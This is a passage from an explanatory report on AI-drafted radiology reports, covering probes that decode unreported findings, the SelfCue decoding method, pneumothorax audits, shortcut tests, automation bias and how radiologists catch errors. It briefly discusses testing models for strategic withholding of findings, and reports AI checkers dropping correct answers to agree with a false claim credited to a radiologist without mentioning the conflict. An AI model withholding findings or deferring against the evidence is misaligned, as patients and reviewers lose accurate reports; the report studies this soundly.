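To see by how much, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for scans without an abnormality and on $d$ for scans with it. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

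$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

An AUROC of 0.848 gives $d\approx1.45$. The AUROC of a single yes-or-no statement is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This average is highest when the cut-off is halfway between the two centres, where sensitivity and specificity both equal $\Phi(d/2)$, or about 0.77. Reducing the score to one yes-or-no statement therefore lowers the AUROC by about 0.08, roughly three quarters of the surfacing gap, even with the best cut-off.

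That calculation doesn't show how much of the gap comes from lost grading. The reports affirmed only about a third of the abnormalities present, and strict yes-or-no statements with such a high cut-off would have an AUROC of about 0.65. The reports scored 0.739, so their wording must preserve some grading, perhaps through phrases such as "possible consolidation".

It is fairer to compare yes-or-no statements with each other. Liang and colleagues used a fixed cut-off to turn the probe's scores into a list of abnormalities for each scan. Their appendix gives the lists' recall and precision alongside those of the reports.

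| | Recall | Precision | Abnormalities per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's list | 0.491 | 0.574 | 2.54 |
| Original model's report | 0.338 | 0.509 | 2.37 |
| Report from a model given the list | 0.365 | 0.590 | 2.01 |
| SelfCue report | 0.452 | 0.577 | 2.40 |
| SelfCue-KD report | 0.434 | 0.580 | 2.25 |

The probe's list contains about as many abnormalities as the original report but has higher recall and precision. Lost grading cannot explain that difference, so part of the surfacing gap is real.

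SelfCue tries to close it by changing the decoding rule. Liang and colleagues retrained the model to accept the probe's list in its prompt. They then ran it twice for each token, with and without the list, and combined the two scores:

$$\text{new score}=\text{score}_{\text{list}}+\alpha\,(\text{score}_{\text{list}}-\text{score}_{\text{no list}})$$

In an invented example, "Consolidation" scores 2.0 with the list and 1.2 without it, and "No" scores 2.4 and 2.5. Using only the scores with the list, the software would select "No". With $\alpha=1$, the setting they used, "Consolidation" rises to 2.8 and "No" falls to 2.3, so the software reports the consolidation.

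Compared with the retrained model that already had the list, this raised recall from 0.365 to 0.452 and hardly changed precision (0.590 to 0.577). The original model's recall was 0.338. The result held when the settings were chosen on separate scans, and the gains over the original model were largest for the rarest abnormalities.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had information it did not report, because the new rule adds listed abnormalities whether or not they are present. The share of reports mentioning a listed abnormality rose from 70 to 90 percent when it was present and from 61 to 86 percent when it was absent. Given a list of the true labels, which the model could not have worked out from the scan, the same rule raised the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.87. Better reports therefore mainly show that the list was accurate. A list from a probe on the image encoder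 worked about as well as one from the language model's internal states.

SelfCue-KD provides better evidence. Liang and colleagues used SelfCue to write a report for every training scan, then trained a new model on those reports. The new model receives the scan without the list, and its image encoder is unchanged, yet it has higher recall and precision than the original. A version trained from scratch did nearly as well as one that started from an already trained model, so it is unlikely that extra training time explains the improvement. The encoder's output evidently contained enough information for better reports, but the original model had not learned to use it. This fits the earlier evidence that incomplete training reports teach models to omit findings.

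In one of the paper's cases, a scan showed consolidation and a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The original model omitted the consolidation from its report, but the probe listed it and both SelfCue and SelfCue-KD reported it. Neither the probe nor any of the reports mentioned the hernia. The consolidation may therefore be a selective omission, and the hernia a missed finding.

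### Two models that detected no pneumothoraces

A November 2026 audit used all these kinds of test except random resampling on a single diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models about 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 432 without, from the public collection ChestX-ray14. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered no to all 864. (The table leaves out the fifth model, MedVLM-R1, which answered no to nearly every question about any finding.)

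| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces detected | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.795 | 0.841 | 0.641 | 0.586 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.613 | 0.545 |
| AUROC, probe, cases with no visible drain | 0.631 | 0.598 | 0.411 | 0.421 |
| AUROC, probe, second dataset | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

Rewording the question didn't help. Across four prompts, Qwen2.5-VL answered no to all 1,728 questions about X-rays with a pneumothorax. When Kale and Bajwa required a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT detected 79.2 percent of nodules but 6.2 percent of pneumothoraces. Its false alarms for nodules rose about as much as its detections, so the nodule result may reflect a greater tendency to say yes.

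Both models still detected none of 100 pneumothoraces at full resolution, so shrinking the images did not cause the failure either. Both also identified the images as chest X-rays. Swapping the images could not help explain the pneumothorax failure, because a model that always answers no gives the same answer for any image. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected only 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces.

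The token probabilities contain a faint signal. For X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.026 relative to "No", but it still ranked these X-rays above those without one slightly more often than chance. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the information is present and the threshold is the problem, but a better threshold would help little. Under the normal model used above, Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC of 0.586 allows at most about 56 percent correct answers on a balanced set, and HuatuoGPT's 0.641 allows about 60 percent.

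#### The chest-drain confound

A more serious problem is that a probe can score well by detecting a chest drain, the tube doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax by letting the air out. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and in some of them the air has gone. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had already found that chest X-ray classifiers did worse when the test excluded images with drains.

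Kale and Bajwa repeated their analysis on the 92 cases of pneumothorax without a visible drain, and the AUROC fell for every model. For the two failing models, it fell to 0.41 and 0.42, below chance. Their probes tended to rank these cases below X-rays with no pneumothorax, which would be expected if the probes had learned to detect tubes and some of the other patients had one. This leaves little evidence from ChestX-ray14 that the failing models encoded the collapsed lung itself. However, 92 cases is a small sample, and the drains were labeled by an AI model. When Kale and Bajwa instead removed the part of the activations that predicted drains, no AUROC changed by more than 0.067.

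They then used SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists have outlined each pneumothorax. The two models again detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest, but the probes reached 0.716 and 0.746. Kale and Bajwa treat this as the decisive test, because radiologists can only outline a pneumothorax that is still present. But they report no drain-free analysis for this dataset. A patient can have a pneumothorax and a drain at the same time, so the drain may still have helped the probes.

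Even at face value, these scores are modest. Under the normal model, they correspond to about 66 and 68 percent correct answers at the best cut-off, while Lingshu's actual answers averaged 81 percent on the same dataset. Kale and Bajwa describe the finding as "suppressed at the output", but acknowledge that the failing models represent it more weakly than the working ones. The weaker representation may be a large part of the problem.

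#### How far the audit applies to drafting

The audit used yes-or-no questions, so it does not show what these models would put in a report. The models also answered with denials, which in a draft report would be false negations, not omissions. They are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may not share the failure. When Gurram and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon on 48 low-resolution X-rays with a pneumothorax, it found the pneumothorax in 30 of them.

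Their own MedScope-4B found none of the 48 and none of another 100. The likely cause is that the first stage of training included only four images of a pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80 percent of that stage's questions about pneumothorax was "absent". When they added X-rays from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without to every training stage, the new version found 53 of the 100, with 5 false alarms among 100 X-rays without one. Nobody has shown that HuatuoGPT or Qwen2.5-VL failed for the same reason.

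### Does a fabricated finding depend on the image?

Similar tests can help trace a fabricated finding. If the model still makes the claim after investigators remove the image, the claim must come from something else, such as the prompt or habits learned in training. If the claim disappears, something in the image probably triggered it, although the claim may still be false. Mall and colleagues gave their drafting model a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped opacity, and it confidently labelled the object a prosthesis. Its activation map was concentrated on the apple.

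In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), MAIRA-2, MedGemma and CheXagent wrote reports without abnormal findings when given a blank image, while MedVersa and several other report generators asserted abnormalities. The paper describes a normal report as reasonable here, though asking for a valid X-ray would be better. In a hospital, reporting "no pneumothorax" from a blank image would be as unfounded as reporting a pneumothorax.

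A model that passes the blank-image test may still give answers that do not depend on the lesion. Gurram and colleagues showed nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 183 blank images, and none of the models reported a finding. The researchers then used software to erase the lesion from the original images and fill the gap with plausible tissue. When shown these edited images, the models reported the erased lesion 42.1 to 56.8 percent of the time.

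To check that the models were not just reacting to signs of editing, Gurram and colleagues made a matching edit elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. They scored each model by taking the share of images with the lesion erased on which it did not confirm the lesion, and subtracting the same share for images with the lesion intact. A model whose answers do not depend on the lesion scores 0, and an ideal model scores 1. Across the full set of 219 lesions, the nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

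A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, examined 36 images from which the finding had been erased and still saw it in 16. On the 20 they judged free of the finding, the nine models together still reported it 43.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval 31.7 to 56.1). These reader results are interim, and the models again answered only yes-or-no questions.

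A good score on edited images may not carry over to unedited ones. MedScope-4B, which was trained on such edits, reported only 9.6 percent of the lesions that had been erased from images. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair having one frame with a polyp and one without, it distinguished the two no better than its base model did.

#### SHOVIR: covering findings in report generation

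Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, apply this approach to whole reports. They use two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, in which boxes mark the location of findings. They cover particular regions and compare the resulting reports with those for the original X-rays. This can reveal two faults:

- In a direct shortcut, the report still mentions a finding after they cover the evidence for it.
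- In a contextual shortcut, the model becomes worse at detecting a visible finding after they cover a different one that often occurs with it.

A direct shortcut can lead a model to fabricate a finding, while a contextual shortcut can lead it to omit one. Suppose a model reports a pleural effusion but stops reporting it when investigators cover the enlarged heart beside it. The effusion is as visible as before, so leaving it out fits the definition of selective omission. Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that shortcuts varied widely between models and datasets. The models with the best reports did not necessarily rely most on the right part of the image.

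Adding a finding can have similar effects. *RoentMod* (2025) used software to insert one abnormality into normal chest X-rays, and every interpretation model it tested then changed its predictions for other abnormalities. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia.

Covering a region is a fairly crude way to test whether a model used it. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, covering the marked region changed 17.5 to 33.5 percent of correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. For atelectasis, it changed none of the answers from two of those models. The two models may have relied on a shortcut, but a partly collapsed lung can also pull on structures outside the marked region, which would still be visible. Some findings also had several marked regions, and the researchers covered only one at a time.

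A fabricated finding can also come from other material given to the model, such as the past reports some systems retrieve. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) uses the term "retrieval-induced hallucination" for a finding that appears in the retrieved reports and the draft but not in the reference report. Running the model again without the retrieved reports would test whether they were the source. The image still needs checking, because the finding may be real but missing from the reference report.

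### Why decodable information is not knowledge or intent

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can predict a finding from the model's activations. This does not establish that the model knows about the finding, because the same finding can be predicted from the original scan, which has no knowledge of it. Liang and colleagues assign the scan an AUROC of 1 by assumption, since the abnormality is visible in it. Similarly, an image encoder can preserve traces of a pneumothorax that the rest of the model never uses.

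The probe is also trained on many labeled examples of a specified finding, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the drafting model's ability. The drafting model has to select which of hundreds of possible findings to mention, usually after training on reports that omit some of them. As the chest drains show, the probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the finding.

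To show that the model uses the information, investigators must change it and see whether the text changes. They could shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with pneumothorax, and compare the effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction. If only the pneumothorax direction makes the draft mention the finding, that part of the activations can influence the report. A negative result is harder to interpret, because Liang and colleagues cite work on medical language models in which researchers could decode the relevant information but could not correct the output with a fixed change of this kind.

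Even a successful intervention would not show that the model omitted a finding intentionally, since a high reporting threshold or a habit learned from incomplete reports would produce the same result. Investigators would also need to test for strategic withholding, for example by changing only the draft's stated purpose, as suggested earlier.

### From test results to a cause

The table applies to a group of similar omissions. For a single draft, investigators should set the cut-off for a positive result in advance, using data from other patients. The label "missed" is always provisional because a better probe might find information that an earlier one did not.

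By these rules, the cause of the pneumothorax failures in HuatuoGPT and Qwen2.5-VL is undetermined, because drains could explain the probe results. The case for selective omission is stronger for the CT model behind SelfCue, because a probe of the model had higher recall and precision than its reports. But Liang and colleagues report no check for accompanying clues, so a cautious reviewer would treat the cause of those omissions as undetermined too.

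| Test results | Cause of the omissions |
|---|---|
| The model answers yes when the finding is present and no for similar images without it | Selectively omitted |
| Reworded or resampled drafts mention the finding clearly more often when it is present | Selectively omitted |
| Drafts stop mentioning a visible finding when investigators cover or remove something else | Selectively omitted |
| Token probabilities or a probe separate images with and without the finding, even when clues such as drains are absent | Selectively omitted |
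| Token probabilities or a probe separate them only when such clues are present, or nobody has checked | Undetermined |
| The model gives the same answer for nearly every image, and nobody has run further tests | Undetermined |
| All five tests are negative, and the same probe method works for other findings or another model | Missed |
| All five tests are negative, but nobody has shown that the probe method works | Undetermined |
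| Investigators have only the draft and the image | Undetermined |

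## Checking a draft before signing it

The cause of an error matters to the developer, but the radiologist who signs the report only has to notice it. How she can do that depends on whether the error is a misstatement in the text or an omission from it.

A radiologist checking a draft for misstatements can go through it one statement at a time. When she reads "Small left pleural effusion," she knows where to look and what to look for, and if the draft has eight statements, she is done after the eighth. When she checks for omissions, she doesn't know where to look or when to stop. She has to read the image as if there were no draft, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

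False negations fall between omissions and other misstatements in how hard they are to check. To confirm "No pneumothorax", the radiologist knows to look at the edge of the lung, but she has to follow the whole edge on both sides. To check "No acute abnormality" properly, she essentially has to read the whole image again.

A correct statement in the draft can also distract the radiologist from an omission. Satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one, could presumably also occur when the draft supplies the first abnormality. For example, a radiologist might confirm the effusion the draft reports and miss the rib fracture above it that the draft omits.

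### Automation bias

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) traces the term "automation bias", meaning over-reliance on automated output, to Mosier and colleagues, who divided it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the automation failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person abandons a correct judgement because of an incorrect automated cue.

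Mosier's omission and commission errors are both errors by the person, whereas an omission from a draft is a gap in the text, and the two meanings of "omission" can conflict. Suppose a radiologist sees the thin line of a pneumothorax, reads "No pneumothorax" in the draft and decides that the line is a fold of skin. She has made a commission error in Mosier's sense, but the signed report contains a false negation, which some of the scoring schemes described earlier would count as an omission.

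Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with a suggested rating from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The experiment tested false statements, so it doesn't show what happens when the software omits a finding.

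Older mammography software comes closer to that situation, because it marks suspicious spots and leaves the rest of the image unmarked. According to Roy and colleagues, Povyakalo and colleagues found that such marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue. Among the six best readers, the marks lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points, a difference that an average over all readers would have hidden. Perhaps the absence of a mark reassured the better readers about cancers they would otherwise have reported.

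Training does not remove the bias. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that accuracy was 90 percent in the first group and 76 percent in the second. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so if the errors did not affect the rest, they lowered accuracy among those who did consult it by about 20 percentage points (14 ÷ 0.7). Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial can show only that the bias persists after training. It cannot support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference to the bias.

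### Radiologists working with drafts

Hong also led a study of how drafts affect the final report. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, and AIRead generated the drafts. *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* describes two reading sessions between October and December 2023, one with drafts and one without. Drafts cut the average reading time by 42 percent, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds.

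The researchers also compared sensitivity and specificity on 258 of the X-rays. Sensitivity improved for several findings. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that it rose from 84.3 to 90.8 percent for a widened central chest outline. The review also reports that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

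An overall rise in sensitivity does not mean that the radiologists caught the drafts' omissions. Let $o$ be the share of real findings that the drafts leave out or deny, $m$ the share of those that the radiologist then misses too, and $k$ the share of correctly drafted findings that she wrongly removes. The share missing from the signed reports is

$$\text{missed}=o\,m+(1-o)\,k$$

Suppose the drafts omit 23 percent of the widened outlines, the radiologists miss 30 percent of those, and they remove 3 percent of the ones the drafts report correctly. The signed reports then miss $0.23\times0.30+0.77\times0.03$, or 9.2 percent, which is a sensitivity of 90.8 percent. These inputs are invented, but they reproduce Hong's result. In this example the radiologists detect only 70 percent of the widened outlines that the drafts omit, although they detect 84.3 percent of all widened outlines when they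 work alone. Some of that difference could arise because the drafts omit the harder cases. To separate this from the effect of the drafts themselves, researchers would have to compare readings of the same X-rays with and without the faulty drafts.

A later study led by Hong gives more reason for concern. Five radiologists used KARA-CXR, a research model from Kakao Brain, on 756 publicly available chest X-rays. This cut reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that the radiologists approved a growing share of drafts unchanged as the study went on.

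Hong and her co-authors interpret this as growing confidence. Unless the later X-rays were easier or the drafts improved, the radiologists' behaviour changed. They may have become used to the model's wording and stopped making cosmetic edits, or they may have checked less, and the acceptance rate doesn't show which.

Drafts that are edited less can still contain more errors. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries than of physician-written ones. But senior physicians who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts.

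Time savings also seem smaller in live practice. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* evaluated a model that drafts reports on all types of plain X-ray at Northwestern Medicine. The researchers compared X-rays reported with drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 to a baseline set matched by study type (AuntMinnie, *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*). Documentation became 15.5 percent more efficient across 12,000 interpretations, with no loss of accuracy or quality, according to Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). That is reassuring about the reports as a whole, but they could still contain a few more omissions and a few fewer misstatements than before.

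### The First Read evaluation

Aidoc announced results for First Read, its investigational drafting software, on November 30, 2026 (*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports colleagues had written with First Read. They scored the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, the peer-review scale used in the emergency department study.

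| | Chest X-ray, with First Read | Chest X-ray, without | CT, with First Read | CT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Aidoc presents the differences as relative reductions of 31 percent for chest X-rays and 45 percent for CT. In absolute terms, that is 15 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 X-rays and 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans. If First Read caused the whole difference, the benefit is substantial and is evidence against the idea that automation bias must make signed reports worse.

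The results call for caution because Aidoc makes the software, announced the results itself and calls the study preliminary. Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring First Read, but it does not make the two groups of cases comparable. Reports written with First Read could have had fewer discrepancies because radiologists used it more on simple scans, or because the more careful radiologists were the ones who used it, and only random assignment would rule this out.

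The discrepancy rates also combine missed and false findings, so one could have risen while the other fell. In the RADPEER-style review, omissions were probably harder to spot than false findings because the reviewers were judging a finished report, much like a radiologist checking a draft. If First Read shifted the remaining errors towards omissions, the reviewers would have overlooked more errors, and the software would look better than it is.

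### How many errors reviewers catch

No known study has planted both omissions and misstatements in AI-drafted imaging reports and counted how many of each radiologists caught. The closest figures come from work on text. Fox and colleagues collected three, from experiments by Biro and colleagues, Bedi and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues. Two more come from Ashoo and from Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*.

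| Material | Reviewers | Misstatements caught | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical text with planted errors (Biro) | Physicians | About a quarter to a third | About a quarter to a third |
| Clinical text beside its source document (Bedi) | Clinicians | – | 50.4% |
| Radiology text with missing words (Shen) | 12 radiologists | – | 42–92%, average 61.8% |
| AI-generated medical information in simulated encounters (Ashoo) | Junior clinicians | 15.8% | – |
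| AI-drafted discharge documents for children (Yesil) | Emergency doctors | 18 of 22 unsupported additions, 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations | – |

Biro's study is the only one that compares the two kinds of error directly, and it found no real difference. This is evidence against assuming that people always catch misstatements more easily, but it may not apply to images. A physician checking a note can search the source for a particular word, but a radiologist can't search an X-ray that way, which should make omissions harder to find. But radiologists are trained to search images, while few physicians are used to rereading an entire source document to find what a summary left out.

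Shen's figures apply even less. Fox and colleagues describe the missing words as detectable from the text itself. An invented example is "nodule measuring 6 in the right upper lobe", where the unit is clearly missing. The draft that omits the man's pneumothorax reads smoothly, so a radiologist who reads only the text has no sign that anything is missing. Even with clues in the text, the least successful of the twelve radiologists missed more than half of the omissions.

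In the discharge document trial, doctors detected some kinds of misstatement much more often than others. They removed 82 percent of the unsupported additions but corrected only 27 percent of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. An added claim may stand out because nothing in the patient's record resembles it, while a wrong expansion looks plausible because it replaces something real. By analogy, a radiologist might delete an invented chest tube but overlook a real effusion that the draft puts on the wrong side. The doctors left most of the wrong expansions uncorrected even though they edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, so editing a draft doesn't guarantee that the doctor has found its errors.

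High stakes may not make reviewers more alert. The junior clinicians in the study that Ashoo describes detected no more of the hallucinations when the consequences were more serious, and 13 percent detected none. They were inexperienced and worked with simulated encounters, so senior radiologists could well do better.

A direct test in radiology would be fairly simple. Researchers could take X-rays with a known, visible finding and randomly assign each radiologist a draft that includes the finding, a draft that omits it, a draft that denies it, or no draft. They would count how many signed reports include the finding. To distinguish a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 75 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, they would need about 150 independent readings in each of the four groups. They could use similar drafts with invented findings to measure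 how often fabrications remain in signed reports.

### Ways of reading with a draft

Several working procedures could help, but they don't address the same errors.

| Procedure | Misstatements | Omissions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the image before opening the draft | Helps if the radiologist keeps to her own reading | Helps if she sees the finding | Much of the time saved |
| Fill in a checklist from the image | Helps for listed items | Helps for listed items | Extra steps on every image |
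| Link each drafted finding to an image region | Makes checking faster | No direct help, and may draw attention elsewhere | Regions may be wrong |
| Show the model's uncertainty | Reveals doubtful statements | Helps only if the model has some information | More possibilities to check |
| Have a second AI system read the image | Helps if its errors differ | Helps if its errors differ | False alarms |

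Reading the image before the draft is the most direct remedy for omissions. The software hides the draft until the radiologist has briefly recorded the abnormalities she sees, then shows where her list differs from the draft. Common arrangements make it easy to read the draft first. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, sending the X-ray to the model, generating the report and pasting it into the reporting system took about three seconds in total, which is hardly enough time for a radiologist to read the image.

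No trial has directly tested this order of reading with AI drafts. Making a judgement first probably offers some protection, but the commission errors Mosier described happen when people give up a correct judgement. Software should therefore keep the radiologist's original list and prompt her for a reason when she drops a finding from it.

The evidence for checklists has a similar gap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in medical students in which cognitive forcing, techniques that make people pause and reconsider, failed to reduce diagnostic errors. That trial did not involve AI drafts or radiologists. Answering item by item did help automatic judges find omissions in clinical notes, but people, unlike language models, can tick boxes out of boredom. The design of the list probably matters. A blank entry requires the radiologist to look at the image, while "pneumothorax: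 absent", filled in by the software from the draft, only gives her a statement to check.

Links between sentences and image regions should make misstatements quicker to check. If clicking on "right chest tube" highlights an area with no tube, the error is obvious. An omitted finding has no sentence and therefore no link. The mammography results suggest that marks can even do harm, at least with older software and skilled readers, if people assume the software has cleared the unmarked areas.

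Showing the model's uncertainty could turn some omissions into statements. In the first section's example, the draft read "No pneumothorax" although the model gave "Small" a probability of 0.30. "Possible pneumothorax" would give the radiologist something to check. This could expose a selective omission, but it cannot help with a missed finding, because there is no useful uncertainty to show. It also depends on whether the probabilities change with the image. If "possible pneumothorax" appeared on every X-ray, radiologists would soon ignore it as they would a standard disclaimer.

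### A second AI check

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first. Suppose a radiologist and an AI checker each miss 20 percent of pneumothoraces. If their misses are independent, both miss 4 percent. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss 20 percent, and the checker adds nothing. With a correlation of $\varphi$ between their misses,

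$$P(\text{both miss})=0.04+0.16\,\varphi$$

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12 percent. A checker that resembles the drafting model is also likely to share its omissions.

Hospitals have tried AI as a second reader of radiologists' own reports, and the resulting workload varied widely. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, compared reports with AI output on more than 111,000 CT studies. The system flagged a study for manual review if the AI result was positive, the report was negative and nobody had looked at the AI result. It raised 46 alerts, and 26 were correct. In *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, the software disagreed with the reports on 21.1 percent of 25,104 X-rays. An external radiologist confirmed a clinically relevant miss in 0.9 percent of those cases, and the hospitals' own radiologists considered 74.5 percent of these misses relevant. That is about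 5,300 alerts for 36 misses that the hospitals' radiologists also considered relevant, or nearly 150 alerts per miss.

The narrow system is much easier to use, but it covers only the findings the AI was set to detect. Palmer reports that many detection and triage tools have failed in practice because radiologists had to double-check too many alerts. In the X-ray study, the vendor supplied someone to sort through the alerts. A hospital that ran the same check before each report was signed would need to sort through them itself.

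A checker that reads only the text takes less work. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which the language model Qwen3 identified 96 percent of internal errors in a set of radiology reports, while radiologists identified 45 to 67 percent. Qwen3 took about 6 seconds per report, and the radiologists took roughly a minute. But Yesil points out that a coherent report that misinterprets the scan would pass. Model A's draft would also pass, because it omits the pneumothorax without contradicting itself.

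Text checkers can look for omissions when the source is also text. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks possible omissions from AI-generated summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one accepted 141 of the 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both accepted 71. For a pipeline built on an ordinary language-model judge, the corresponding numbers were 83 and 17. The clinicians' disagreement shows that what a summary should include is partly a matter of opinion. For an imaging report, an image model would have to supply the candidates, but a short ranked list still seems sensible because it limits how many alerts a radiologist has to read.

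Software can also block a doubtful entry instead of just flagging it. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, using simulated radiology paperwork without images. AI agents made a high-severity error in 19.4 percent of tasks when they had only basic permission checks. Fixed rules plus a language-model checker reduced the rate to 13.2 percent, but about two thirds of the blocked actions would not have caused an error.

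The second system should read the image before it sees the draft. Roy and colleagues had four AI models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false claim. The strongest model abandoned 10 of 13 correct answers when the claim was presented as a radiologist's statement, but only one when it was presented as a software tool's output. The study used only 20 questions, and the claims also differed in format, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the whole difference. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the conflict, and the strongest model changed its description of one image to agree with the claim. If a hospital shows its checker a draft under a radiologist's name, the checker could easily agree with the draft without independently assessing the image.

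### Time saved and errors signed

In Hong's five-reader study, drafts saved 14.4 seconds per X-ray, or 24 minutes over 100 X-rays. This is harmless if radiologists only spend less time dictating, but not if they spend less time searching the image, which is how they find omissions.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that AI assistance reduced the average reading time in a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds on X-rays where the AI found nothing, and stayed about the same on those with findings. If the AI is right, reading normal X-rays faster helps a busy department. But the group where the AI found nothing also includes any X-ray on which it missed the only abnormality, and the radiologist spends less time on that one too.

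Drafts can reduce the total number of missed findings even if radiologists become worse at catching omissions. In the earlier calculation, radiologists working alone missed 15.7 percent of widened outlines. With the same invented inputs, drafts lower that figure if radiologists catch more than about 42 percent of the widened outlines that the drafts omit. If they catch fewer, they miss more with drafts than without them. Some of the text-based detection rates are above this threshold and others are below it, so we can't tell from them whether drafts would reduce missed findings.

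Drafts can also help some patients while harming others. A draft that mentions a faint nodule may help a patient whose radiologist would have overlooked it. Another patient, with a pneumothorax that the draft omits, may be worse off than if the radiologist had worked alone. A lower overall error rate can justify using drafts, but the second patient's risk still needs to be addressed.

A department could use part of the saved time to check drafts that report no abnormality, where omissions are most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are of this kind, and the radiologist reads those X-rays before seeing the drafts. If she loses the full 14.4 seconds saved on each, she still keeps 9.6 of the 24 minutes saved overall. This would not protect a patient whose draft mentions an effusion but omits a fracture. For those X-rays, she would still have to keep searching after confirming what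 the draft reports.

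## Auditing AI drafts in routine practice

A radiologist who signs a draft that omits a pneumothorax may learn of the error only if the patient gets worse or a colleague happens to look at the same X-ray. The same is true of reports radiologists write themselves, so departments already recheck some of those. The methods they use can be extended to AI drafts, but most don't count omissions reliably.

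### How departments audit radiologists' reports

In scored peer review, a radiologist reading a new scan also looks at the patient's previous one and rates a colleague's report on it, for example on the RADPEER scale. This adds little work, but the reviewer has the colleague's report in front of her and may be reluctant to give a poor score to someone she works with.

Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including good catches, and discuss them without assigning scores. British departments do this in radiology events and learning meetings (REALM), formerly called discrepancy meetings. Brady considers "discrepancy" a better word than "error" for many such cases, because conscientious radiologists can reasonably disagree.

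Learning meetings help explain errors but can't show how common they are. Kim and Mansfield based their classification on 1,269 errors discussed at conferences in a US Army medical centre over eight years, or about 160 a year. Brady cites an estimated day-to-day error rate of 3 to 5 percent. At that rate, a department that reads 100,000 studies a year would make 3,000 to 5,000 errors, and its meetings would cover only those someone had noticed and thought worth discussing. Even so, most of the errors Kim and Mansfield collected were failures to report something visible. They classed 42 percent as under-reading and another 22 percent as satisfaction of search.

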